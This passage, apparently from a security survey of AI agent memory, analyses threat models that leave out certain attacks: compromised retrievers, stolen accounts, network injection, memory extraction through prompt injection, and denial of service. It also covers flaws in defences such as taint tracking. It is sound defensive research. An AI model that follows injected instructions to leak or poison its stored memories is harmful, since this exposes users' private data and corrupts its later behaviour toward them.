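A study of agent memory can reasonably leave out attacks on training data. A behaviour learned in training has no entry in the memory store, so the user can't delete it and the program can't label it. It also takes effect without retrieval. Most steps in a memory attack, and most defences against one, would therefore be irrelevant. Leaving these attacks out doesn't show that training data is safe.

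### A compromised embedding model or retriever

None of the five threat models mentions this attack by name. Three rule it out because under them the attacker cannot change the memory system or the agent's configuration, and Dash and colleagues rule it out by assuming the attacker has no privileged access.

An attacker would struggle to write one memory entry that closely matches many unrelated requests if the embedding model works as intended. A malicious model could place every request close to the attacker's entry and far from the genuine ones. The attacker would then not need to guess what the user will ask, which is otherwise the hardest problem for an attacker who controls web content.

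An attacker who controls a retriever that only selects entries depends on memory more than most attackers do, because the retriever can return only what is in the store. The argument that a strong attacker doesn't need memory therefore fails here. The attacker might not have to plant anything. Chen and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with a supplier's temporary payment procedure that is valid until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the expiry date, and in July it pays an obsolete account. A corrupted retriever could cause the same mistake by returning an outdated entry and withholding the correction. Both entries would be genuine, so origin labels would not reveal the problem.

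Whether this attacker is realistic depends on where the retriever comes from. A developer who downloads an embedding model trusts its publisher, and one who uses an outside service trusts the company that runs it. If a settings file specifies which model to use, a script like the one in MemoryTrap might be able to change that setting. Simple checks would help, such as verifying that the model file is the expected one and regularly testing whether known requests still return the right entries.

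### Stolen accounts and infrastructure

Das and colleagues assume that nobody has broken into the user's email account or the systems that carry the mail. Their attacker can use a free email address and a misleading display name, but can't send a message that appears to come from the user or alter messages from the user's real contacts. Zou and colleagues exclude attacks on the network and the browser.

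Someone with full control of an account can read the mail and send messages directly, so they need the assistant's memory only to keep influencing it after they lose access. Suppose a thief uses a stolen password for an hour and tells the assistant to remember a false preference. Changing the password locks the thief out but leaves the memory in place, where it can affect sessions for months. Recovery from a stolen account should therefore include a review of the assistant's memories, just as it should include a check for unfamiliar mail-forwarding rules.

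Attacks through a contact's compromised account are harder to classify. An attacker who takes over a colleague's mailbox can send a payload from an address the user knows. The email is still outside content because the user's own account is intact, but the agent may be more likely to act on it. A defence that treats the whole inbox as untrusted would cover this attack, but one that exempts known senders would not.

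An attacker who controls the network between the agent and a website could insert a payload into any page the agent opens. This helps with memory poisoning mainly because the attacker no longer has to hope that the agent visits a page containing the payload. Encrypted connections normally prevent this attack. Analysts can reasonably exclude it for agents that refuse unencrypted pages and invalid certificates, and developers can enforce both rules.

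### Theft of memory contents by querying

In memory extraction, an attacker gets the agent to reveal what it has stored. If users share a store, one user might retrieve another's entries just by asking questions. Zou and colleagues mention such leaks when they exclude shared memory from scope. If stores are private, the attacker needs either access to the user's session or an injected instruction that makes the agent look up its memories and send them out.

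Das and colleagues do not allow their attacker to read the memory store directly, although their attack is designed to steal data. It steals the message in which the user later reveals personal details. The stored entries would be another obvious target, and the researchers cite a 2025 demonstration in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger used prompt injection to steal a user's ChatGPT history and memories.

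Analysts can reasonably treat extraction and poisoning as different goals, since extraction violates confidentiality and poisoning corrupts the agent's memory. But an attacker who extracted the stored entries could also poison the memory more easily, by wording a second payload to outrank them. If the agent can both read outside content and send data out, the same analysis needs to cover both attacks.

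Taint tracking would stop the injected version of the attack if the labels are complete, because a session that has read the attacker's page can no longer use tools that send data. It would not stop a user of a shared store from reading another user's secrets in the agent's answers. To prevent that, the program must check that the user is allowed to see each entry before retrieving it.

### Denial of service

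A denial-of-service attack is meant to make a system unusable. No threat model in the table mentions it, perhaps because a seller or a thief has little to gain from an assistant that has stopped working. Yet over half of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on real websites in their large survey were meant to disrupt or degrade AI systems.

Disruption is also easier than most goals, because the agent doesn't have to obey the text, which only has to take up space. In a sliding window, a very long page can push out the user's earlier sessions. In a vector store, entries that match common requests can crowd useful memories out of the results, as happened in *Zombie Agents*, where copies of the payload made up nearly half of the entries retrieved.

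Repairing a poisoned memory can also damage genuine memories. In *MemSecBench*, Chen and colleagues poisoned agents' memories and then asked each agent to repair its own, without saying what was wrong. On average, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases but kept all the required genuine memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. Full repair rates ranged from 21% to 93%, and both extremes used the same memory system, A-MEM, with different agent programs and models. A user who could point to the false entry would probably get better results. Even so, an attacker who only wanted to damage the memory store might succeed because of the repair.

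Some defences let an attacker disable part of the assistant. Under the taint-tracking rules of Das and colleagues, a session that retrieves any tainted memory can't send email. The rule would prevent theft, but an attacker could exploit it to block sending with one harmless-looking email that the assistant saves and retrieves often. In a design that loads every memory into every session, a single tainted entry would stop the assistant from sending any email until someone deleted the entry. A developer could avoid this by leaving tainted memories out of a session by default and loading them only when the user asks for them.
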